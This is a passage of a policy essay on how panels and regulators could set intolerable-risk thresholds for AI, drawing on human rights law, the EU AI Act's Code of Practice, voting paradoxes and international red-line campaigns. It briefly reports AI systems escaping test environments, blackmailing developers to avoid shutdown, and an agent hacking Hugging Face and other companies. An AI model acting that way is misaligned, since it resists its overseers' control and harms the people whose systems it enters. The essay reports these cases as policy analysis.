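Agency A, which tolerates up to one extra expected death a year and counts nothing else, would accept both systems. An agency that measured everything in money would probably disagree. At Righetti's figure of $8.75 million for a death, the benefits system is worse if each denial costs more than about $44. But choosing a common unit is itself a value judgement, and readers can't see that judgement in the total.

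A human rights specialist would ask more questions about each system.

| | Plant system | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rights are at stake? | Workers and neighbours | Claimants and their families |
| How grave is the harm? | Death | Lost income, perhaps a lost home |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Partly, if payments resume quickly |
| Is there discrimination? | Perhaps, if the plant is in a poor minority district | Probably, since most victims are from one minority |
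| What remedy is there? | Compensation for relatives | Appeal and back payment, if claimants learn of the error |

Specialists could accept these answers and still rank the two cases differently. One might put the plant first because death is irreversible, and another the benefits system because its harm is certain and reaches so many people. Both would agree that the ministry has to fix its system even if the plant is more dangerous. The plant isn't excused either, because a 1% yearly chance is a thousand times the limit that British nuclear inspectors apply to accidents killing 100 people or more.

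Something like the benefits case has already happened in the Netherlands. Tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a risk model that counted foreign nationality against applicants. Some families lost their homes, and some lost custody of their children. Repaying the money could not restore the years those children had spent in care. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

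### Rights as limits on trade-offs

Suppose the benefits system saves the government $600 million a year, or $60 for each of 10 million taxpayers, while 200,000 wrongful denials cost claimants $2,000 each, or $400 million in total. The net gain is $200 million. Someone who takes rights seriously would reject this reasoning, because small gains to many people cannot justify depriving a minority of money that the law entitles them to. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over such calculations.

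An economist could give the claimants' losses extra weight, because $2,000 matters far more to a poor family than $60 does to an average taxpayer. That would improve the calculation and might reverse the result, but a large enough saving would still justify the denials, and a right is supposed to rule out that justification.

Few rights are absolute, however. Torture is always banned, but governments may limit privacy or free speech for good reasons. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit must be proportionate and must respect the essence of the right. Judges therefore weigh rights against other interests. In doing so, they ask two questions that a comparison of totals leaves out: whether a less harmful measure would have worked, and whether anything remains of the right afterwards.

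### Whether a threshold can express a right

The Berkeley report is the most direct attempt to turn a right into an AI threshold. Raman and colleagues would treat discrimination as intolerable when a model's bias exceeds acceptable industry standards for fairness and causes a substantial disparity in outcomes. They also want regular audits that compare outcomes between demographic groups. They say a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity, provided auditors also look at people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The lower figure matches a rule of thumb American regulators have used since 1978 to spot biased hiring.

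The ratio depends on which outcome the auditor compares. Suppose 750,000 of the people entitled to benefits belong to the minority and 1,250,000 do not. The system wrongly denies 20% of the minority claimants and 4% of the others, which makes 150,000 + 50,000 = 200,000 denials. An auditor who compares approval rates gets 80% ÷ 96% = 0.83 and passes the system, while one who compares denial rates gets 20% ÷ 4% = 5 and fails it badly.

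Raman and colleagues don't specify which outcome auditors should compare. A regulator could fix that by requiring them to compare wrongful denials, since those are what hurt people. The reference to industry standards is a bigger problem. If every company's model is biased, a level of bias that is acceptable by industry standards may still be high. Comparing a model with its rivals can similarly make a growing danger look normal.

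The legal scholar Karen Yeung is more sceptical of the whole approach. The title of her 2025 paper asks whether risks to fundamental rights can be "managed" alongside risks to health and safety. Ziosi and colleagues cite it for the view that describing such harms in terms of risk management still faces significant conceptual and practical difficulties. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications* (MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, 2024), which Yeung co-wrote, suggests one of these difficulties. It defines harm as interference with a fundamental right. On that definition, a ministry that refuses someone a fair hearing harms them even if the hearing would have changed nothing, yet the harm would be zero on a scale of financial losses.

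The idea of an "acceptable" number of rights violations is also odd. A factory may release a small amount of a pollutant without wronging anyone, but a ministry that discriminates against only 50 people has still wronged those 50. Whether a right has been violated also depends heavily on context. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) note in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that European regulators had never before used product standards and the CE safety mark to certify respect for fundamental rights. They argue that such standards can't certify it, because a judge must look at the circumstances to decide whether a violation has occurred.

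The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), published by Europe's trade union confederation, ETUC, describes a draft standard from European standards bodies that covers risks to rights as well as risks to health and safety. The draft aims to reduce both to "an acceptable level of risk".

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, think the two approaches are compatible if regulators consider severity first and weigh the possible harm to rights against the system's purpose. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) similarly proposes using a model from climate science to estimate the size of a risk, then weighing the system's benefits against it.

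Much of this disagreement depends on how a threshold is used. A disparity of 5 to 1 is strong evidence of a problem, and a regulator doesn't need a complete theory of equality to halt the system and investigate, but a ratio of 0.83 is much weaker evidence that there is no problem. Thresholds for rights are therefore more useful for identifying problems than for approving systems, and a company that stays below a threshold should still have to answer individual complaints.

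### Bans for some uses, estimates for the rest

A middle position uses rights to decide what to prohibit and risk estimates to manage what remains. The EU's AI Act roughly follows this approach. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (Katanich, 2026) lists the Act's bans on AI that manipulates or exploits people, scores them on their behaviour, predicts whether an individual will commit a crime, or gathers facial images indiscriminately. The Act also prohibits emotion recognition at work and in schools, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. A ban on sexual images of children and of people who have not consented takes effect in December 2026. Makers may sell systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in welfare and hiring, if they reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

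An advantage of this arrangement over a single threshold is that a company can't defend social scoring by showing that it harms very few people. Regulators also don't have to estimate how many people it harms, so they can focus on systems for which an estimate would help.

The division is not strict. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so someone has to estimate the probability of harm before applying the ban. Other bans have exceptions. For example, an employer may use AI to read workers' emotions only for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues see these exceptions as the result of weighing rights against other important aims.

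Most of the difficulty is in the second part. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the EU has never published a specific method for calculating these risks, and the Act lets companies take some systems out of the high-risk category if they judge them to pose no significant danger. The researchers warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses a method that puts its product in a lower risk category. The EU's rights agency (FRA) interviewed AI developers, sellers and users for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and warned that the Act's broad definitions could also create loopholes.

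*The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the EU weakened protection by moving away from rights-based laws such as its data protection regulation. That criticism is fair to the extent that a claimant's protection depends on how a company rates the risk of its own software. But the Act's bans are in effect rights-based rules, and banning every risky system would also stop useful ones.

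For frontier models, the middle position would likely mean a short list of prohibited uses and capabilities, with risk thresholds for everything else. Raman and colleagues propose something close to this, in which regulators could forbid AI in sensitive fields, such as healthcare or lending, when estimates of the risk are too uncertain. Regulators could lift such a ban once they had better evidence, whereas a ban based on rights would not depend on the risk estimate.

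### Volker Türk's red lines

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called on countries that host or supply AI companies to unite around "agreed red lines", and asked for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. He also wanted governments to consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

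A week later he published an open letter. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he asked governments to make companies disclose serious incidents and check how their work affects human rights. He wrote that no company should decide by itself "which risks the world must accept", and that governments should judge AI primarily by its effect on human rights. He welcomed the industry's own proposals for outside evaluation but thought voluntary measures were far from enough.

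Türk's demand for verification is easier to act on than his demand for red lines. He came closest to drawing a red line when he said that AI that escapes its test environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". Taken literally, this would rule out existing models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported escapes or similar incidents. It would also be hard to apply fairly, because an escape depends on how secure the test environment is as well as on the model. A company could avoid crossing the line by making its test environment more secure or by running fewer tests.

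### Present harm and future catastrophe

Critics say the security framing of AI risk neglects the harm that AI already does. Domino and Weedon extend this criticism to the warnings about runaway AI that company leaders published in September 2026. They argue that such warnings treat risk as a property of the model, so people look to the company's engineers for a solution and pay less attention to who is responsible and what the victims are owed.

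Domino and Weedon's best example is the attack on Hugging Face. An independent investigation identified several human decisions about design and configuration that contributed to the attack, although news reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May. Domino and Weedon point out that governance was outside the investigation's scope. A human rights specialist would have started with governance, asking who approved the experiment and what OpenAI owed the companies whose systems its agents entered.

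This shows that a dramatic story can obscure responsibility, but it is weaker evidence that worrying about catastrophe reduces concern for present harm. In survey experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, people who read about existential risk from AI did not become less worried about AI's immediate harms. Legislators and research funders have limited time and money, so they could still shift attention away from present harms even if the public worries about both.

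The main reply to Domino and Weedon is that a catastrophe would be the gravest violation of human rights. A pandemic that killed millions would have the greatest scale and scope, and nobody could give the dead a remedy. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) quotes Türk's letter warning of "irreversible change" that would also affect later generations. Under the Guiding Principles, such a harm would rank near the top of any list, even if it were unlikely.

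Courts have also treated carelessness about a possible disaster as a violation of the right to life. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum below. Experts had warned the authorities about the danger two years earlier. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible because the authorities had known of the risk and not done enough to protect the residents. A government that ignored good evidence of danger from an AI model could face a similar claim.

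The reply doesn't justify neglecting everything else. If severity always outweighed probability, a panel could spend all its time on the least likely route to extinction while the ministry kept denying benefits. The Istanbul judgment suggests a reasonable limit, because it concerned a danger that experts had identified and the authorities could have reduced. Domino and Weedon are also right that the word "catastrophe" doesn't specify who would suffer or who should be held responsible. A threshold for pandemics could address those questions, for example by requiring the company to show that it could compensate victims.

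### Whether rights language can stop a release

Rights become more precise when courts apply them to specific cases. Without that, the phrase "human dignity" is little help to an engineer who has to decide quickly whether to halt a deployment. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. UN News (2025) reports that, according to Türk, judges in several countries, including Brazil, Colombia and Britain, have recently ruled that businesses can be held responsible for abuses connected with their operations or suppliers.

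SyRI's legal basis dated from 2014, so the ruling took about six years. That is too slow for a frontier model, especially one whose weights anyone can download. The AI Act doesn't provide a quicker route. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), it lets authorities gather information and test systems, but creates no tribunal that could halt a deployment on fundamental rights grounds alone.

A panel could instead derive specific rules from rights in advance. It might require the ministry to suspend its system if a monthly audit found that it wrongly denied any ethnic group more than twice as often as the others, or if claimants could not get a human review within 30 days. The example system, with its ratio of 5, would fail the first audit. Some rules could also apply before release. Raman and colleagues consider it intolerable for a model to comply with requests for illegal toxic content, which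 includes sexual images of children, and authorised testers can check for that.

These rules are no vaguer than a test of whether a model is "substantially more useful" for making weapons, and they may be easier to check. Someone still has to choose the thresholds of "twice" and "30 days". A human rights lawyer can help by explaining what courts have accepted and which groups to compare.

### Rights that states disagree about

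The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, have not accepted the same rights. The main human rights treaties are two covenants from 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic and social rights. The United States has ratified only the first and China only the second. A red line based on free speech would therefore rest on a treaty that China has only signed, and one based on the right to social security would rest on a treaty that the United States has only signed. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that countries brought competing proposals for governing AI to the Human Rights Council in September.

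China and the United States still share substantial human rights obligations. Both have joined the treaties against racial discrimination, torture and genocide, so a state benefits system that mostly failed one racial minority could conflict with an obligation both have accepted. They might not honour it. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims may amount to crimes against humanity, and the United States ratified the racial discrimination treaty on terms that keep people from relying on it directly in American courts.

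Disagreement between states is a much greater obstacle to a global threshold than to a national one. A Dutch panel can rely on European law even if the United States and China disagree with it, and can keep a product off the Dutch market, but it can't stop a company abroad from training a dangerous model. A global panel would probably have to begin with the few prohibitions that nearly every state accepts. These would cover a model that helped plan a genocide but might leave out much of the surveillance that human rights groups worry about most.

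## The problems of deciding together

A panel could include companies, governments, affected people and every kind of specialist and still decide badly. The closest thing to a full trial of such a panel is the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Nearly a thousand participants were involved, some of whom were helping to write rules that would apply to them.

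### Unequal access to the EU Code

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, according to Euronews (2025). After an opening session on 30 September 2024, participants met online in four working groups and could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. They included civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and firms that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Because the Code was mainly for the companies that make the models, those companies also had separate workshops with the experts.

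*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the two routes gave very different access. The Commission had approved nearly 400 organisations. About 350 of them could attend only the large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on them. Officials usually considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or post comments. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the guest list for the model makers' workshops.

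The European Commission had promised to share minutes of these workshops with all participants, but insiders told the investigators that it never did. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them to expect only minor changes.

The companies also complained. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. A lobby paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned that the Code risked imposing overly prescriptive and unnecessary rules that would hamper innovation in Europe. Google was right by head count, since model makers were about 30 of nearly 400 organisations. But head count is a poor measure of influence when model makers meet the drafters in a small workshop and the other organisations send in questions.

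In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) trace the changes across four drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory and the law firm Slaughter and May add details about the third.

| Draft | Risks that companies must assess | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | One list of six systemic risks | – |
| Second, December 2024 | A mandatory list and a weaker list "for consideration" | – |
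| Third, March 2025 | Large-scale illegal discrimination moves to the weaker list | Performance indicators disappear and copyright duties soften |
| Final, July 2025 | The weaker list disappears, and companies must consider risks to fundamental rights | Protection for whistleblowers disappears |

Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change on discrimination, in identical wording. The experts gave their own reasons for it, although the matching requests make it look like capture. They wanted to build on safety frameworks that many companies already used, and they thought harms to rights arose mainly in the products built on a model. Civil society participants replied in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025) that almost none of the company frameworks seriously addressed human rights, and that the way a developer trains a model affects how people are treated in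 every product built on it.

European lawmakers made similar objections, and the final draft dropped the weaker list, so the companies did not control the outcome. But they kept part of what they had won, because the four dangers the final Code singles out for particular attention (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation) do not include discrimination. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose president was one of the participating experts, says in *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the last stages consisted of a few rounds of open feedback followed by several closed workshops with model makers. Torchio and Goodger, who are kinder to the Commission, think it managed most of the process skilfully but became less open around the time of the third draft.

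### Taking away the power to refuse

The companies' greatest advantage may have been that they could refuse to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some European officials judged success by whether the big companies signed, which let the companies extract concessions by threatening to stay out. Nemitz and Oueslati also report that the Commission showed the latest text only to a few leading American companies. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the text was final. Most of the others eventually signed, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

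Civil society groups could not make a comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but other groups stayed because they feared the Code would be weaker without them. One participant worried that by staying they were giving the result a "rubber stamp".

There was also a dispute about the consultants who helped run the consultation. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman. One of the firms had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. A professor of public management told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The ties still matter because, according to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised participants' written comments for the drafters.

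WITNESS, a human rights organisation, wants to end closed sessions with industry. That goes a little too far for a panel on dangerous capabilities, because a company may have test results it cannot safely reveal to competitors or the public. The panel could hear such evidence in private but bargain in the open. It would publish every request to change the text, show each draft to all members on the same day, and pay for the time of groups that can spare only one or two people.

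Openness would not remove the companies' threat to refuse, however. To remove it, the panel needs a way to proceed without their consent. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission had one, since it could adopt the Code without any signatures. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) write in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a research note for the European Parliament, that the Commission can give the Code general validity across the EU unless a qualified majority of member states' experts objects. If officials had made clear from the start that they would use this power, refusing to sign would have given a company much less leverage. This remedy also deals most directly with the conflicts of interest that worried the specialists in the Oxford and OECD survey.

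### When the votes contradict one another

Equal access would not guarantee a coherent decision. Suppose a panel of three groups, with one vote each, agrees that a risk is intolerable only if the model has a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards.

| Group | Is the capability present? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Is the risk intolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Yes | No | No |
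| Security experts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Academics | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three groups think the capability is present, and two of the three think the safeguards are inadequate, so under the panel's rule the risk is intolerable. But only the security experts find it intolerable, so a direct vote would let the release go ahead. The two results conflict even though each group's views are consistent and the votes are counted correctly.

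Around 1990, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes two ways to avoid it. Members can vote on the premises, here the capability and the safeguards, and let the rule determine the result. Or they can vote only on the conclusion, and the panel ignores their views on the premises.

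For a rule of this kind, voting on the premises is always at least as strict as voting on the conclusion. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) notes that any conclusion that passes a direct vote also passes a vote on the premises. If more than half the members think both conditions hold, more than half must think each of them holds.

A different rule can reverse this. Suppose a risk is intolerable if the model is too dangerous in either biology or cyber security. One group thinks the model is too dangerous only in biology, another only in cyber security, and the third in neither. If the panel votes on each danger separately, it clears the model on both by two votes to one, even though two of the three groups find the risk intolerable. So the choice of questions can decide the result, and a company that understood this would have a reason to try to influence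 which questions the panel votes on.

### Which vote to trust

*The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares the two procedures, assuming that each premise has a true answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of three groups judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of them are right about one premise is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If the capability is present and the safeguards are inadequate, a panel that votes on premises reaches the right result about 61% of the time (0.784²).

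Under the other procedure, each group has to be right about both premises, which happens 49% of the time. The chance that at least two groups are right about both is also about 49%.

| What is true | Chance of "intolerable", voting on premises | Chance of "intolerable", voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability present, safeguards inadequate | 61% | 49% |
| Capability present, safeguards adequate | 17% | 11% |

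Voting on premises catches more real dangers but also raises more false alarms. The gap in the first row, about 13 percentage points before rounding, is also how often the paradox occurs in that case. Members of real groups read the same reports, so their errors are not independent, and the true frequency could be quite different. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice.

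Members can also manipulate a vote on premises by misstating their views. In the first example, industry wants the release to go ahead. If it votes "no" on the capability despite believing otherwise, that premise is rejected by two votes to one and the model is cleared. The academics, who also think the risk is tolerable, could get the same result by pretending to trust the safeguards. In a vote on the conclusion, neither group would gain by misstating its view.

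Even so, a panel on intolerable risk should probably vote on premises when they are matters of fact. A missed catastrophe is usually worse than a delayed release, and the public can check a decision more easily when the panel states its view on each premise. To discourage gaming, each group should publish its evidence with its vote. The panel should also define "inadequate" beforehand, for example as blocking fewer than a given share of attacks in an agreed test. Otherwise a group that tolerates a lot of risk will call almost any safeguard adequate, and a disagreement about values will look like one about facts.

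Working out both results before announcing either would be sensible. When they conflict, more testing may help, because the groups that would accept the release have incompatible reasons. Industry thinks the model is dangerous but well guarded, and the academics think it is poorly guarded but harmless. If a new test convinced the academics that the capability was present, they would join the security experts in opposing the release, and the results would no longer conflict. If it convinced industry and the security experts that the capability was absent, all three groups could accept the release.

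### Consultation and the pace of releases

More tests and votes take time. The EU Code took a little over nine months from its opening session to publication on 10 July 2025, and missed the deadline in the AI Act by ten weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, about two months after launching Astra. At that pace the company would release four more versions during a consultation as long as the EU's. The newer model solved Britain's Zero Energy test in about a third of the time its predecessor needed, so a threshold a panel had set using the September model might have been out of date by December.

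Yet the EU's process was too fast for many of those involved. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised its inclusiveness but found the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge required to be barriers. The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, nearly a month late, and the European Commission wanted written comments by 30 March. Participants sometimes had to request a speaking slot before seeing the document they wanted to discuss. A company with a large policy team can read a long draft in 19 days, but a charity with one person on the subject may not manage it, so a shorter schedule would have increased the companies' influence.

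Agency A's limit of one extra expected death a year does not become obsolete when a better model appears, because it sets how much harm the agency will accept regardless of the model, but the capability threshold derived from that limit may need revision every few months. A broad panel could therefore deliberate slowly about how much risk to tolerate, perhaps every few years, which would give ordinary citizens time to take part in the decision they are best placed to make. A technical agency would keep the capability threshold consistent with the panel's answer.

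In the meantime somebody has to set a threshold. A regulator could publish an interim one within weeks, on the advice of a small group, and name the date on which the full panel would review it. Climate negotiators did something similar when they adopted 2°C and ordered a review. But interim thresholds tend to stay. The first number becomes the one everyone argues about, and companies build their plans around it. Because the small group has to work quickly, it may also copy a number from a company's existing framework.

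What happens if the review date is missed therefore matters as much as the date. If the threshold lapses, companies gain by delaying the review. If the threshold automatically becomes stricter, companies have a reason to help finish the review on time, but campaigners who want a stricter limit gain by delaying it. Automatic tightening is the better choice for irreversible dangers, because the worst result of a campaigner's delay is usually a postponed product.

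Fixed review dates are also not enough on their own. According to Torchio and Goodger, the EU must review its Code by 2027 at the latest, which could be two years or more after it took effect. Several generations of models can appear in that time. A regulator could bring the review forward whenever a model exceeds specialists' expectations, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on the Zero Energy test.

### Who answers for a panel's mistake

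Suppose that under the EU Code, a model passes a threshold that turns out to be too loose, and people die. Thirteen experts wrote the Code, nearly a thousand participants influenced it, and two official bodies, the Commission's AI Office and a board of member states' representatives, published an assessment of its adequacy on 1 August 2025. A company then chose how much risk was acceptable. Each could say, with some justification, that someone else made the crucial choice. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

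ALLAI objects to the last step in particular. It thinks no systemic risk is acceptable, and that commercial companies should certainly not decide otherwise. The first claim is hard to defend if any chance of large-scale harm counts as a systemic risk, because only a ban on all powerful models would satisfy it. The second claim is much stronger. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise says that model makers keep significant discretion over how they interpret and carry out their duties. That discretion makes it harder to tell whether a failure came from the company or the Code.

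A joint decision can also protect a company from liability for harm it caused. Nemitz and Oueslati expect American courts to treat a company that ignores the Code as careless. By the same logic, a company that followed a loose threshold could argue that it had taken reasonable care, since campaigners and officials helped write the rules. The victims might then get no compensation from anyone. To prevent this, a law could let courts consider compliance as evidence of care without treating it as a complete defence.

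Requiring unanimity would probably make matters worse. Members who doubt a proposal may go along with it to avoid seeming obstructive, and the panel may then issue a decision that nobody really supports or feels responsible for. A majority vote with published dissents is less harmonious, but it lets the public see what each member believed.

The best-supported arrangement is for the panel to recommend a threshold and for a named minister or agency head to adopt or reject it with published reasons. Under this arrangement, the company would be liable if it hid a bad test result. If a security specialist honestly underestimated the number of attackers, the panel would correct the estimate, but nobody should sue her, because few specialists would serve if they could be sued for honest mistakes. If the threshold allowed too much risk even though the evidence was accurate, the minister would answer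 to the legislature and the voters.

Affected communities may dislike giving a minister the final say, because it turns the panel's vote into advice the minister is free to ignore. One compromise is to make the recommendation binding unless the minister publicly rejects it within a fixed period. An outside body can also check the official. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes such a check. A member of the European Parliament complained about possible discrepancies between the AI Act and the Code, and the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to explain.

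### How baselines drift

Responsibility can also disappear over time, when each company measures its model's marginal risk against its rivals' latest release. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, attackers always use the most dangerous one available, and each new model raises expected deaths by 0.9 a year. Agency A permits each model to add up to one expected death a year, so it allows every release while the total keeps rising.

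| Release | Added deaths compared with the rival's latest model | Added deaths compared with the situation before the first release |
|---|---|---|
| Company X's first model | 0.9 (no rival yet) | 0.9 |
| Company Y's first model | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Company X's second model | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Company Y's second model | 0.9 | 3.6 |

Agency A accepts all four releases if it uses the rival's model as the baseline, and the danger ends up at more than three times its limit. It accepts only the first release if the baseline is fixed. No company has lied or broken a rule, and nobody decided that 3.6 deaths were acceptable.

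Several current policies allow this. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by comparing its model with competitors' models. Anthropic's new policy commits it to match rivals' safety efforts, and Fortune (2026) judged that the policy leaves the company much less constrained by its own rules than before. Matching could raise standards if one company moved ahead, but it could also lower them if each company waited for the others. The EU Code normally requires outside evaluators to assess a new model, but exempts one that is "similarly safe" to a model already on the market. ALLAI considers this a loophole, because similar models can carry different risks depending on who uses them and how. Torchio and Goodger are less worried because they expect companies to want each release to look different from the last, which would make the exemption harder to claim.

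There is a good argument for comparing a model with its rivals. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, as some did from cheap open models in autumn 2026, holding one model back does not protect anyone. The rival's model is the right baseline for a single company deciding what difference its release would make.

The argument is much weaker for a regulator, because a regulator can restrain both companies. X says its model adds little danger because Y's exists, and Y says the same about X's. Each statement may be true, but together they justify a level of danger that neither company could have justified alone. A panel that adopts the companies' baseline gives up its main advantage over them, its ability to consider the whole market.

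A panel should therefore fix a baseline date and require two figures for each release: the risk added since that date, and the risk added to what is available now. The first would show how far the total had risen, and the second whether blocking this model would help. If the total was over the limit but the new model would not add to it, the panel could let it through and act against the models responsible, if their weights were not already public.

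A fixed baseline has problems too. Hospitals may improve their defences, or a vaccine may make an old danger less serious, and after some years the comparison with 2026 will mean little. The panel can then choose a new date, but it should do so by open vote and state the accumulated risk. Otherwise companies will ask for a new baseline whenever they approach the limit.

### Seats without obligations

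A national panel can set a baseline only for the companies it governs. If a foreign developer keeps releasing more dangerous models, domestic companies will ask for the same freedom. The campaigns and meetings of the past 15 months were attempts to reach an international agreement or to persuade governments to seek one.

In September 2025 more than 200 people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, they included 10 Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

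In October 2025 another campaign, organized by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. This would give both scientists and the public something like a veto, which is unusual among the proposals. But the campaign's statement did not name anyone to judge whether either condition had been met.

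In July 2026, AI company staff made a more modest request in a letter about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing and training their successors. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace" progress at the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). The chief executives who called for slower development in September did not commit to slowing down if their rivals refused.

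The UN process has had the widest participation. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve as individuals, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other stakeholders. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay write that 170 countries, industry and civil society found some common ground on mechanisms for governing AI. They still list independent tests against agreed thresholds as a need, so the meeting evidently did not set any.

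On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" among large economies on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

| Process | Who had a seat | What they agreed | What binds anyone |
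|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Individual signatories, no governments | That governments should set red lines by the end of 2026 | Nothing |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence | Individual signatories | A ban with two conditions for lifting it | Nothing |
| Staff letter and chief executives' statements | AI companies and their employees | That progress may need to slow down | Nothing |
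| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; 170 countries, industry and civil society | Some common ground on mechanisms | Nothing yet |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments, including the US and China | Nothing yet | Probably nothing, since G20 declarations have no legal force |

The UN's scientific panel presented its first assessment in Geneva, but Bogantes Zamora and Finlay say there is no formal channel for bringing its evidence into the negotiations. They want one before the next session in May 2027. They also propose a trust fund, like the one that supports climate scientists' meetings, to pay for governments, researchers and civil society groups that cannot afford to attend. The fund would be a cheap way to address unequal attendance, but it would not give more bargaining power to countries with no frontier AI company, which have little to offer or withhold in a negotiation.

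### Whether a few countries should move first

Many people doubt that 170 countries can agree on anything strict in time. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. Waiting for a wide agreement can also delay national laws. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so a slow negotiation in the G20 could postpone binding rules in Britain.

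Small groups have moved faster. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three American state laws on frontier AI issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), which described reports of AI agents hacking companies as "a warning shot to us all". Their states had binding laws while Congress was still comparing proposals. However, those laws let the companies decide how much risk to tolerate, which is the hardest question.

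A crisis does not always produce an agreement. The incidents of 2026 were serious enough for OpenAI to halt training, but the international response so far has been limited to statements and plans. Governments might act after something worse, but relying on a disaster to bring them together would be reckless, since a threshold is meant to prevent one.

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) point out in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. A crisis and a small coalition helped produce the treaty that banned most nuclear tests. For years, talks among many nations had stalled over inspections. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. The following July, negotiators from those two countries and Britain met in Moscow and agreed in less than two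 weeks to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other countries joined later.

The treaty also had predictable faults. The three powers left out underground tests, which they wanted to continue. France and China did not join, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. People living downwind of the test sites took no part in the Moscow negotiations, although they benefited from the result.

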